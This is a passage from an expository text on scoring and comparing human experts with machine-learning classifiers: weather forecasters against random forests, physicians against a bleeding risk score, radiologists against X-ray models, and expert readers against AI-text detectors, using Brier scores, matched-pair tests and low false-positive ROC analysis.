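Hill, Schumacher and Jirak (2022), in *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts*, used the same method for Days 4 to 8. They again trained on nine years of archived forecasts, but from a newer version of the weather model, and tested on October 2020 to April 2022. The random forests were significantly more skilful than the forecasters on Days 4 and 5. On Days 6 to 8, neither was much better than climatology.

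Forecasters lost skill largely because they issued few outlooks. On Day 7, they drew only a handful of 15% areas in the test period, while the forest gave some places at least 15% on up to ten days. The forecasters were quite skilful when they did draw an area, particularly on Day 4.

Hill and colleagues describe several reasons for this caution:

- Forecasters prefer to introduce a threat later, rather than announce it early and then have to move or withdraw it.
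- They believe that local weather offices dislike it when the SPC reduces a published probability, because this complicates their messages to the public.
- Their task is to forecast organised severe thunderstorms, so they leave out some situations that are likely to produce scattered reports. The reference label counts any report, and the forests had trained on such reports.

The comparison therefore measures the SPC's outlook policy as well as its forecasters' judgement. A forecaster may think a storm is 20% likely and still leave the map blank.

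The forecasters were also not fully independent of the forests. Hill and colleagues write that forecasters began looking at the forests' output in early 2022, but elsewhere they write that forecasters had already used it for an outbreak in December 2021. Forecasters who follow a good model become more accurate, so this probably narrowed the gap in the last few months of the test.

More recent research has focused on improving machine-learning forecasts. *Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing of AI Weather Forecasts* (Hua, Sobash and colleagues, 2025) compared several machine-learning systems for Days 1 to 8, using a test period from February to July 2024. The best system used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and processed the whole sequence of forecast days together. It was significantly more skilful than a simpler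 network that treated each day separately. Forecasts for Days 6 to 8 often improve only modestly on climatology, according to *Real-time Emulator-Based Medium-Range Convective Hazard Forecasts*, a project page from the US atmospheric research centre NSF NCAR.

### Fixed levels against continuous probabilities

The two Hill studies handled the fixed levels differently. In the 2020 study, the researchers interpolated between the forecasters' lines, so a point halfway between the 15% and 30% lines counted as roughly 22%. Everything outside the lowest line counted as zero. The forests' probabilities stayed continuous, including those between 0 and 5%, which forecasters couldn't express. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that these low probabilities gave the forests a substantial advantage on Day 1, but they don't say how large it was.

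In the 2022 study, Hill and colleagues replaced each probability, whether from the forecasters or the model, with the midpoint of its range. Probabilities below 15% became 7.5%, those from 15% to 30% became 22.5%, and higher ones became 65%.

To see how much the treatment matters, suppose severe weather follows 60 of 1,000 forecasts. Suppose also that the machine-learning model is perfectly calibrated, and that the forecasters outline exactly the places where it gives a probability of 20% or more.

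| Machine's probability | Forecasters' level | Forecasts | Severe weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 700 | 14 |
| 10% | None | 200 | 20 |
| 20% | 15% | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | 30% | 20 | 10 |

The base rate is 6%, so the reference Brier score is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. If the forecasters' levels count as 0%, 15% and 30%, their Brier score is

(34 × 1² + 16 × 0.85² + 64 × 0.15² + 10 × 0.70² + 10 × 0.30²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0528,

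and their skill score is 1 − 0.0528/0.0564 = 0.064. The machine's is 0.122, nearly twice as high, although both sides picked out the same dangerous places.

A fair comparison can either round the machine's output to the forecasters' levels or replace each forecaster level with the frequency of severe weather observed at that level. Here those frequencies are 3.8% (34/900) outside the lines, 20% inside the 15% line and 50% inside the 30% line.

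| Treatment | Forecasters' skill | Machine's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Levels at face value, machine unrounded | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| Both rounded to 0%, 15% and 30% | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Both rounded to 7.5%, 22.5% and 65% | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Levels at their observed frequencies, machine unrounded | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Rounding tests whether the machine would still do better if it had to use the forecasters' levels, and in this example it wouldn't. Observed frequencies show how much a user who knows the forecasters' record can learn from their outlooks. The remaining gap of 0.018 exists because the machine separates places with a 2% chance from those with a 10% chance. The forecasters may also know the difference, but they can't express it with the levels they use.

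The frequencies should come from separate cases, as with yes-or-no answers. A poorly calibrated machine should get the same correction. The random forests for Days 4 to 8 tended to understate probabilities above 15%, so correcting only the forecasters would be unfair to the forests.

Midpoints are a weaker choice because they are guesses. Where severe weather is rare, 7.5% is too high for a blank part of the map, and 65% is probably too high for an area that forecasters marked as 30%. Using midpoints affects human and machine-learning forecasts equally when they fall in the same range, but it can make both look worse against climatology, which is not rounded.

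In the 2022 study, the forest's scores depended heavily on the lowest level. When Hill and colleagues added a 5% level, the forest's AUC on Day 4 rose from 0.62 to above 0.8, and its skill score rose above 0.07. Its Day 8 score became significantly better than climatology's. The underlying forecasts were the same, so the original levels had hidden most of the forest's ability to distinguish events from non-events.

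The midpoint rule counts a day marked "predictability too low" as 7.5% everywhere, the same as a day on which forecasters expect no severe weather. A better approach would be to treat the label as a separate level and look up how often severe weather followed it.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Replacing levels by observed frequencies removes one component of the Brier score. To see which, group the cases by the probability stated. Let nₖ be the number of cases in group k, fₖ the probability stated for them, oₖ the share that turned out positive, and o the base rate of all N cases. Then

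Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o × (1 − o)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies differ from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

For the hundred invented cases, the components are:

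| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0 | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.216 |
| Classifier with every score halved | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Reviewer, answers read as 0 or 1 | 0.098 | 0.028 | 0.24 | 0.310 |
| Reviewer, answers read as frequencies | 0 | 0.028 | 0.24 | 0.212 |

Halving the classifier's scores makes its reliability worse but doesn't change its resolution. The reviewer's two Brier scores also have the same resolution, although they are very different. Her answers separate positives from negatives slightly better than the classifier's scores do, but treating them as certain adds a reliability penalty of 0.098.

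Forecasts lose resolution on a low-signal day because no forecaster can sort the cases into groups with very different frequencies. The uncertainty remains, and the best available forecast is the base rate, which has a skill score of zero. A forecaster can still do worse by stating confident probabilities that the evidence doesn't support. Declining to make a bold forecast on such a day is sensible, and treating the refusal as a forecast of 0% or 7.5% penalizes the forecaster for a calibration error they may not have made.

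### The lowest score a perfect forecaster can expect

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster states p. The event happens with probability q and contributes (1 − p)², or fails to happen and contributes p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term disappears when p = q, which leaves q(1 − q), the score that even a perfect forecaster expects.

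This is why raw Brier scores from easy and hard cases can't be compared, as Hoessly showed with the osteoporosis and smoking models. On quiet days with a true probability of 2%, a careless forecaster who says 20% has an expected score of 0.0196 + 0.0324 = 0.052. On uncertain days with a true probability of 40%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.24, which is more than four times as bad.

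The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the fixed levels lowered forecasters' skill in the 2020 study. Their forecasts counted as zero outside the lowest line. If the true chance there was 2%, each of those forecasts scored worse by 0.02² = 0.0004. That is a loss of about 0.02 in skill relative to climatology's expected score of 0.0196, or nearly half of the forest's advantage on Day 2. The real loss was probably smaller, since the true chance would be well below 2% on many days.

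Comparing a reviewer and a classifier on the same cases avoids the problem, because the floor is the same for both. Dividing by a reference score, as in the skill score, helps only if the reference score reflects how difficult the cases are.

### Which reference to beat

What a skill score means depends on which reference the analyst chose.

The overall base rate is the easiest baseline to beat. Suppose half of all forecasts are for winter, when severe weather follows 2% of them, and half are for spring, when it follows 18%. Forecasting these two rates from the season alone gives a Brier score of 0.0836, while a constant forecast of 10%, the overall base rate, gives 0.09. The seasonal forecast therefore has a skill score of 0.07, which is higher than the SPC forecasters' score on Day 2.

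The same person's skill is zero when the reference is each season's base rate. That reference already includes the seasonal differences everyone knows about, so the score measures whether the forecaster can tell one winter day from another.

For Days 4 to 8, Hill and colleagues used a demanding reference of this kind. They calculated the frequency of severe weather for each place and time of year from reports between 1990 and 2019, smoothed over 15 days and 120 km. Hua and colleagues used the observed base rate. If this was a single rate for the whole test, their systems could raise their skill scores just by forecasting higher probabilities in May than in February and in Oklahoma than in Oregon. Their scores would then tend to be higher than those of an equally good system in the Hill study.

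The third possible reference is the classifier. If forecasters and forest have skill scores against the same climatology, the forecasters' skill relative to the forest is

1 − (1 − forecasters' skill) ÷ (1 − forest's skill).

For wind, this gives 1 − 0.871/0.895 = 0.027 on Day 1 and 1 − 0.935/0.892 = −0.048 on Day 2. The forecasters were clearly better than climatology on Day 2, but replacing the forest's forecasts with theirs would still have given worse forecasts.

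The same choice arises when a classifier defers cases to a reviewer. The hundred invented cases came from a batch of 1,000 with a base rate of 35.5%. When the reviewer's answers are read as frequencies, her skill score is 0.125 against the batch's base rate, 0.117 against the deferred cases' own base rate of 40%, and 0.019 against the classifier. The first score partly reflects the higher rate of positives among deferred cases. The second shows that she can distinguish positive from negative cases among those deferred. Only the third is relevant to whether her answers should replace the classifier's, and it falls to about −0.02 when her frequencies come from the other cases.

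A reviewer with a negative score against the classifier may still have something to add. To measure that contribution, an analyst should score the blend against the classifier as the reference. For hail on Day 1, that gives 1 − 0.853/0.921 = 0.074.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

People use a forecast to decide whether to act, for example by closing a school or moving aircraft under cover. If they act when the forecast probability exceeds a threshold c, and a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c, then the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score.

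If the event happens, the user misses it whenever c is above p. Adding up the penalty of 1 − c over those thresholds gives (1 − p)² ÷ 2. If the event doesn't happen, the user acts needlessly whenever c is at or below p, and adding up the penalty of c gives p² ÷ 2. In both cases the average penalty is half the squared error.

This average suits a public weather forecast, whose users have many different thresholds, but it suits a clinic less well. According to Flores and colleagues, Assel and co-authors argued in 2017 that the Brier score is inadequate for clinical decisions because it gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might act at a 5% or 20% chance of cancer, but wouldn't wait for 90%.

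Assel and co-authors preferred net benefit, a measure at one chosen threshold:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × c ÷ (1 − c).

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.25. The invented classifier, which flags everything that scores 0.4 or more, has a net benefit of 0.34 − 0.36/3 = 0.22. The reviewer's net benefit is 0.22 − 0.13/3 = 0.18. At a given threshold, ranking the options by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by expected cost.

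Where people can't agree on one threshold but can agree on a range, Flores and colleagues average the cost only over thresholds from a to b:

average cost = [mean of (y − p′)² − mean of (y − y′)²] ÷ (2 × (b − a)).

Here p′ is the stated probability, raised to a if it is below a and lowered to b if it is above b. The outcome y, 0 or 1, becomes y′ in the same way. Their version again omits the factor of two. Differences between probabilities that are both below a or both above b no longer count, because they would not change any decision within the range.

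Whether the reviewer or the classifier has the lower average cost can depend on the range of thresholds. If the invented reviewer's answers count as frequencies, her average cost over all thresholds is 0.106 and the classifier's is 0.108. But if everyone agrees that a miss is between two and four times as bad as a false alarm, c lies between 0.2 and 1/3, and over that range her average cost is 0.152 and the classifier's is 0.140.

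Flores and colleagues compared four models on real data on breast cancer risk, including one they had trained with a 2% decision threshold in mind. Some guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, and others above 3%. The model trained for the 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the other three, but its bounded score between 1.66% and 3% was the best by about 18%. Its probabilities were therefore more useful in the range where doctors disagree about treatment, though poor overall.

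Flores and colleagues also reanalysed Assel and co-authors' examples and found that the bounded score ranked models much as net benefit did at a 5% threshold. The remaining disagreement is about averaging net benefit over several thresholds. Net benefit treats the value of finding a true case as fixed, but patients may differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment. Flores and colleagues argue that this makes the average hard to interpret, and that the bounded Brier score handles such differences better. The argument has no practical effect for a clinic with one agreed threshold. If a clinic uses a range, the main danger is choosing it after seeing the results, since a different range may favour a different model.

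Whether a user benefits from a machine's finer probabilities also depends on the threshold at which they act. In the example of 1,000 weather forecasts, the skill score was 0.104 for the forecasters, with each level assigned its observed frequency, and 0.122 for the machine. The whole difference comes from thresholds between 2% and 10%. An emergency planner who acts at 5% would have a total cost of 36 with the forecasters' outlook and 26 with the machine's. A user who acts only at 15% or more would make the same decisions with either.

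## Emergency physicians and a risk score for bleeding patients

When a patient arrives at an emergency room with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, a physician has to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23, helps with this decision by adding up points for factors such as blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. Under US and international guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

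A physician can also learn things that the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. Alur and colleagues used a toy model to show that an inaccurate expert can still have extra information. They also tested whether physicians have such information, using the records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. A case was positive if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of cases were positive. Each admission counted as a prediction of a positive case.

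| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 76% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 81% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 67% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 57% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 16% |

The physicians were less accurate than the score at most thresholds, and less accurate than sending everyone home, which would have been right 58% of the time. But they accepted many unnecessary admissions to avoid misses. At a threshold that misses about as few patients, the score is no more accurate than they are. Their operating point is almost exactly on the score's ROC curve, so the table can't show whether they know anything that the score doesn't capture.

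### Shuffling decisions between matching patients

The null hypothesis of the test is that the physicians add nothing to the recorded facts. If X stands for those facts, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the physician's decision, it says that

Y is independent of Ŷ, given X.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the physicians admit one and send the other home. If the null hypothesis is true, the admitted patient is no more likely than the other to turn out positive, so swapping the two decisions should do no harm on average. The test checks this in five steps:

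1. Pair the patients whose recorded facts match most closely, using each patient only once.
2. Count the errors in the physicians' real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. Alur and colleagues did so 1,000 times.
5. Find the share of shuffled sets that have fewer errors than the real decisions, counting ties as half. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

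For a small example, take six pairs of patients with identical records.

| Pairs | Decisions | Outcomes | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | One admitted, one sent home | Only the admitted patient is positive | Two more errors |
| 5 | One admitted, one sent home | Only the patient sent home is positive | Two fewer errors |
| 6 | Both admitted | One positive, one negative | None |

The real decisions contain three errors, two in pair 5 and one in pair 6. Swapping pair 6 doesn't change the number of errors, so it has no effect on the test. Coin flips can arrange the other five pairs in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. Only swapping pair 5 alone gives fewer errors than the real decisions. Five arrangements give exactly three errors: the one with no swaps, and the four that swap pair 5 and one of the first four pairs. Counting each tie as half, the p-value is (1 + 2.5) ÷ 32 = 0.11, so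 four right and one wrong could easily be luck. If the physicians had also been right about pair 5, the p-value would be 0.5 ÷ 32 = 0.016.

### The result for the bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues ran the test with different numbers of pairs. Every pair matched exactly, except 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

| Pairs | Pairs in which a swap matters | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
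|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The first row is easy to check by hand. Six pairs affect the result, so there are 64 possible arrangements. One is better than the real decisions and six tie with them. Counting each tie as half gives 4 ÷ 64 = 0.0625, close to the simulated 0.061.

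Of the 1,000 exactly matching pairs, only 44 could count for or against the physicians, who were right in 42. The result doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because each swap in these pairs either adds one miss and one false alarm or removes one of both. It also doesn't show how often the physicians' knowledge matters, since the other 956 pairs were uninformative.

The test can detect that a forecaster has extra information even when her forecasts are poor. Alur and colleagues simulated their toy expert, whose mean squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 compared with 1.33), and the test detected her extra information in 94% of the simulated data sets. The test is less sensitive with fewer pairs. In another simulation, it had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in about 60% of 150 informative pairs. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right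 in about 75% for the test to have the same chance.

### Imperfect matches

If two paired patients differ slightly, a physician may have admitted the sicker one for reasons that are in the record. Swapping the decisions would then add errors even if the physician had no information beyond the record, so the test could falsely indicate expertise.

For exact matches, both arrangements of the two decisions are equally likely under the null hypothesis. For inexact ones, let ε be the largest amount by which the chance of either arrangement differs from one half. Alur and colleagues prove that, with L pairs, the risk of a false positive rises by at most

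1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ.

With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, that is 9.5 percentage points. This is a worst case, but the problem can be severe in practice. In a simulation with 500 cases and three continuous features, the forecaster had no extra information, yet the test wrongly detected expertise every time when it used all 250 possible pairs.

The bleeding data contain many exact matches because the score sorts measurements such as haemoglobin into a few bands. Physicians see the exact values, so they might tell two "identical" patients apart by differences within a band. Alur and colleagues repeated the test with the exact values. No two patients matched perfectly, but in the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps added errors and 6 removed them. The bands are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

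### When the decision affects the outcome

The test also assumes that the physician's decision doesn't change the outcome. That assumption may be wrong here, because only admitted patients can have an urgent procedure in hospital, and some of those procedures may treat bleeding that would have stopped anyway.

Suppose a physician decides between identical patients by tossing a coin, and that 40% of the patients she admits have a procedure while 5% of those she sends home come back. If she admits one patient in a pair and sends the other home, the chance that the admitted patient has a procedure and the other does not come back is 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. The chance that the admitted patient has no procedure and the other comes back is 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. Her random choices would therefore seem to be right about 13 times as often as they were wrong.

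Alur and colleagues argue that the hospitals' practices greatly reduce this problem, which is related to selective labels. A specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs a procedure, and the records show when a discharged patient comes back. However, the records only cover returns to the same health system, so a patient who went home, bled again and sought care elsewhere could count as a correct discharge. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes. Chance can't explain the 42 to 2 split, but some of it may come from how the study defined a positive case.

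### Groups of cases that look the same to a model

Exact matches between cases are rare when each record has many measurements, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah therefore look for groups of cases that a chosen set of models can't distinguish (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024).

If the set contains only one classifier, each group consists of the cases with the same score. The hundred invented cases form three such groups. Suppose the reviewer's 35 flags are divided among them as follows.

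| Score | Flagged cases | Positive among them | Unflagged cases | Positive among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| 0.4 | 14 | 9 (64%) | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 24 | 4 (17%) |

At every score, the cases she flagged were more often positive than those she didn't flag. If her flags were shuffled among cases with the same score, they would mark 22 or more positives in only about 1 in 200 shuffles. So she seems to have information the score doesn't include.

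The covariance between her flags and the outcomes measures this within each group:

covariance = share flagged and positive − (share flagged × share positive).

In the middle row, it is 9/40 − (14/40 × 16/40) = 0.085. It would be zero if her flags were unrelated to the outcomes.

For a larger set of models, Alur, Raghavan and Shah call a group of cases indistinguishable if, within the group, the covariance between each model's prediction and the outcome is between −α and α, where α is a small number. None of the models can then do much better in that group than giving every case the same probability. If a reviewer's judgement still predicts the outcome there, she is adding information that none of the models provides.

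They also prove how much her judgement can help. Within each group, an analyst fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from her judgement. Its mean squared error is lower than that of any model in the set by at least

4 × covariance² − 2α.

In the middle row of the invented set, α is zero and the formula gives 0.029. The actual improvement is 0.032, although this comes from the same cases used to fit the line. If the covariance is zero, the line is flat and her judgement has no effect.

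The set of models can be infinite. In one experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models were decision trees up to five levels deep, using 33 features extracted from the photographs. A predictor built from these trees was 72.2% accurate, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. People's guesses still predicted success within every set of photographs that the trees couldn't tell apart.

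Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the bleeding patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They used decision trees up to three levels deep to form seven groups from the records of 2,893 patients, and tested the physicians on the other 724. The physicians' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups. But adding the decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. That conclusion was based on separate error margins for the two figures. Because both figures come from the same patients, a test of each patient's difference in error might have found the improvement significant.

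### Radiologists and eight chest X-ray models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah also used the method to compare radiologists with eight models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The models were trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and the test used another 500. Eight radiologists read the test images. Three were the reviewers, and the majority vote of the other five served as the reference label.

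Overall, the three radiologists and the eight models performed about equally well. The researchers then sorted the images into two groups by the models' yes-or-no answers. In one group of 148 images, nearly 30% of the total, every model answered yes every time. The published rates imply that 106 of these images were positive and 42 were negative.

| | Positives found, of 106 | False alarms, of 42 | Total errors |
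|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 106 | 42 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 24 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 22 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 34 | 41 |

Alur and colleagues report that all three radiologists did better than every model on this group of cases, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between yes-or-no answers and outcomes. Each model gave the same answer for every case in the group, so it scored zero however many of its answers were right.

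The radiologists had information that the models' answers lacked, but following their advice would barely have reduced the number of errors. Radiologist 1 said no for 35 patients, 17 of whom had the condition, so following her would have removed 18 false alarms and added 17 misses. A hospital that considers a miss at least 15% worse than a false alarm would do better to keep the models' answers than to replace them with those of any one of the three radiologists.

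The comparison also limits each model to one threshold. Models like these usually produce a continuous score, and a higher threshold might have separated some of the 148 images. Comparing a reader's single point with a classifier's whole curve creates the opposite problem. The reference label may also favour the radiologists, because it came from other radiologists, who may share their habits.

The results were similar for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and for fluid around the lungs. At least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on a sizeable minority of patients. The pattern looked similar for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs, but there were too few data to be sure.

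### What the extra information is worth

In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman measure information by how much it improves decisions. They use the same kind of subtraction as v(C, R) − v(C), with a payoff the analyst chooses to suit the decision.

The choice of payoff matters a great deal. The next table gives the total harm for the hundred invented cases, counting each false alarm as 1. "Both" means the best decision for each combination of score and flag.

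| Harm of a miss | Score alone | Reviewer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| 3 | 54 | 67 | 52 |
| 6 | 60 | 121 | 60 |

The reviewer's flags are the same in every row, and so is the evidence that they contain extra information. If both errors are equally bad, that information prevents five errors. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, it reduces the harm by only 2. If a miss is six times as bad, the clinic should flag everyone whatever she says, so her information is worth nothing. (These figures flatter the combination slightly, because its decisions were chosen using the same cases.)

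The clinic must also pay for her time. With equal costs, it needs 100 readings to prevent five errors, or 20 readings for each error. It could skip the 30 cases that score 0.2, because her answer never changes the best decision there. This approach chooses cases by the value of her answer. Fact-checking researchers have tested a different method, which chooses the cases on which the AI is least confident.

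These calculations assume that people use the information as well as possible, which they often don't, and Guo and co-authors acknowledge this limitation. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), a later paper by the same group, describes an experiment on spotting manipulated videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%. People also used different information from the AI, but that does not in itself make their judgements better. The AI gave more weight to flickering faces, while people were more influenced by whether someone in the video had dark skin.

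Alur and colleagues avoided the problem of people misusing advice by assigning each group of bleeding patients to one decision-maker. In each of the seven groups, the hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy left a single group to physicians and automated 86% of decisions. Its true positive rate was 97.4%, compared with 99.7% for the physicians, and its false positive rate was 53.6%, compared with 77.0%.

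Among 1,000 patients, 420 of them positive, that means about 10 more misses and 136 fewer unnecessary admissions. The policy is better than leaving every decision to physicians only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use because guidelines call for a true positive rate of at least 99%.

Most of the reduction in unnecessary admissions probably doesn't come from the physicians' extra information. Admitting everyone who scores above 2, which requires no physician's judgement, gives rates of 97% and 57% in the full data set, close to the policy's. The policy's small advantage may not hold for other patients, because the researchers identified the best policies using the same 724 patients on whom they reported the results.

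Another policy automatically admitted everyone in the highest-risk group and left all other decisions to physicians. The physicians had also admitted everyone in that group, so the policy automated 7.6% of decisions without changing any.

A hospital could also try to give the model the information physicians have. If their advantage comes from asking about blood thinners, recording the answer would let a model use it. *ComplLLM* (2026) takes a similar approach with written text. It builds on the work of Guo and co-authors by training a language model to find and explain useful information that existing decisions have missed. After adding new facts, the hospital could repeat the shuffling test, matching patients on both the new and old facts, to check whether physicians still know something extra. If swapping the physicians' decisions no longer added errors, and there were still enough close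 pairs to detect an effect, the new facts would probably account for most of the physicians' extra knowledge.

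## Expert readers and detectors of AI-written text

The classifiers in this section are programs called detectors, and a positive is a text written by a language model. A university that suspects students of handing in AI-written essays usually cares more about avoiding false alarms than misses, because each false alarm accuses an honest writer. Emergency physicians have the opposite priority and accept many unnecessary admissions to avoid a single miss.

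Most people are poor at recognising AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews experiments on this, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers gave human and AI-written news almost identical ratings. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly called texts fake.

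### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, 2025) looked for people who could detect AI-written text more accurately. They took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications and had language models write a counterpart to each one. Readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60, with each batch half human-written, and were never told which of their answers were right.

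Five people read the first batch of articles. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they flagged 57% of the AI-written articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then tested ten more people with similar experience on five difficult articles. Five passed, and four of those also got at least 54 of the first 60 articles right. These four and the original high scorer became the experts.

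The first two batches contained plain output from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third contained reworded GPT-4o articles, and the fourth contained plain articles from o1-pro, a newer model. For the last batch, o1-pro was instructed to sound more human. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI articles flagged, of 150 | Human articles flagged, of 150 | Last batch: AI flagged, of 30 | Last batch: human flagged, of 30 |
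|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 145 | 10 | 27 | 7 |
| Reader 2 | 132 | 18 | 26 | 3 |
| Reader 3 | 89 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reader 4 | 146 | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| Reader 5 | 140 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Majority of the five | 149 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Pangram, version for disguised text | 149 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| GPTZero | 126 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Binoculars, strict threshold | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors, and Binoculars is open-source. The paper gives GPTZero an overall true positive rate of 85.3%, but its five batches average 84%.)

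Individual readers were wrong about 4% to 21% of the articles, while their majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300. Rewording the AI-written articles barely affected the readers, but it reduced Binoculars' detections from 29 in the first batch to 4 in the third. Reader 3 took informal language as a sign of a human author and missed 55 of the last 60 AI-written articles. Reader 1 raised three false alarms in the first four batches and seven in the last, although nobody had altered the human articles. Perhaps the disguised articles made this reader more suspicious of the others.

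The panel's vote clearly caught more AI-written articles than GPTZero or Binoculars, but its lead over Pangram is uncertain. The panel and Pangram each missed one AI-written article, and Pangram wrongly flagged four human-written articles while the panel wrongly flagged none. If both were equally prone to false alarms, a four-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

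### The low end of the ROC curve

Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90 of those. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector also wrongly flags 495 honest students. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags about 10. If both errors are equally bad, one extra percentage point of false positives cancels out 99 points of true positives. The university can therefore use only the far left of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is very low.

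AUC reveals little about that region. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the chart's width, so even a complete failure there lowers the AUC by at most 0.01. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A scores 90% of AI texts above every human text. It can't distinguish the other 10% from human texts at all.
- Detector B scores 90% of human texts below every AI text. It can't distinguish the other 10% from AI texts at all.

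In both cases, 90% of the pairs of one AI text and one human text are in the right order and the other 10% are no better than chance, so both AUCs are 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95.

| False positive rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% |

To flag only 0.1% of all human texts, detector B can flag only 1% of the tenth of them that it confuses with AI texts. AI texts get the same scores as that tenth, so the detector also catches only 1% of AI texts.

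Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate. They score a sample of human texts, set the threshold so that only the permitted share exceeds it, and count the AI texts above it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call the permitted share a policy cap. They tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching AI passages. These are the results for passages by Claude Opus 4:

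| | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of six genres | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.000 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| AI passages missed at a 5% cap | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Missed at a 1% cap | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Missed at a 0.5% cap | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% |

Originality.ai had a higher AUC than GPTZero in five of the six genres, but it missed far more AI text at the 1% cap on false positives. GPTZero's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so it had little more than one operating point, much like a reviewer who answers yes or no. It flagged 0.7% of human passages at that point and could meet a cap below that only by flagging nothing.

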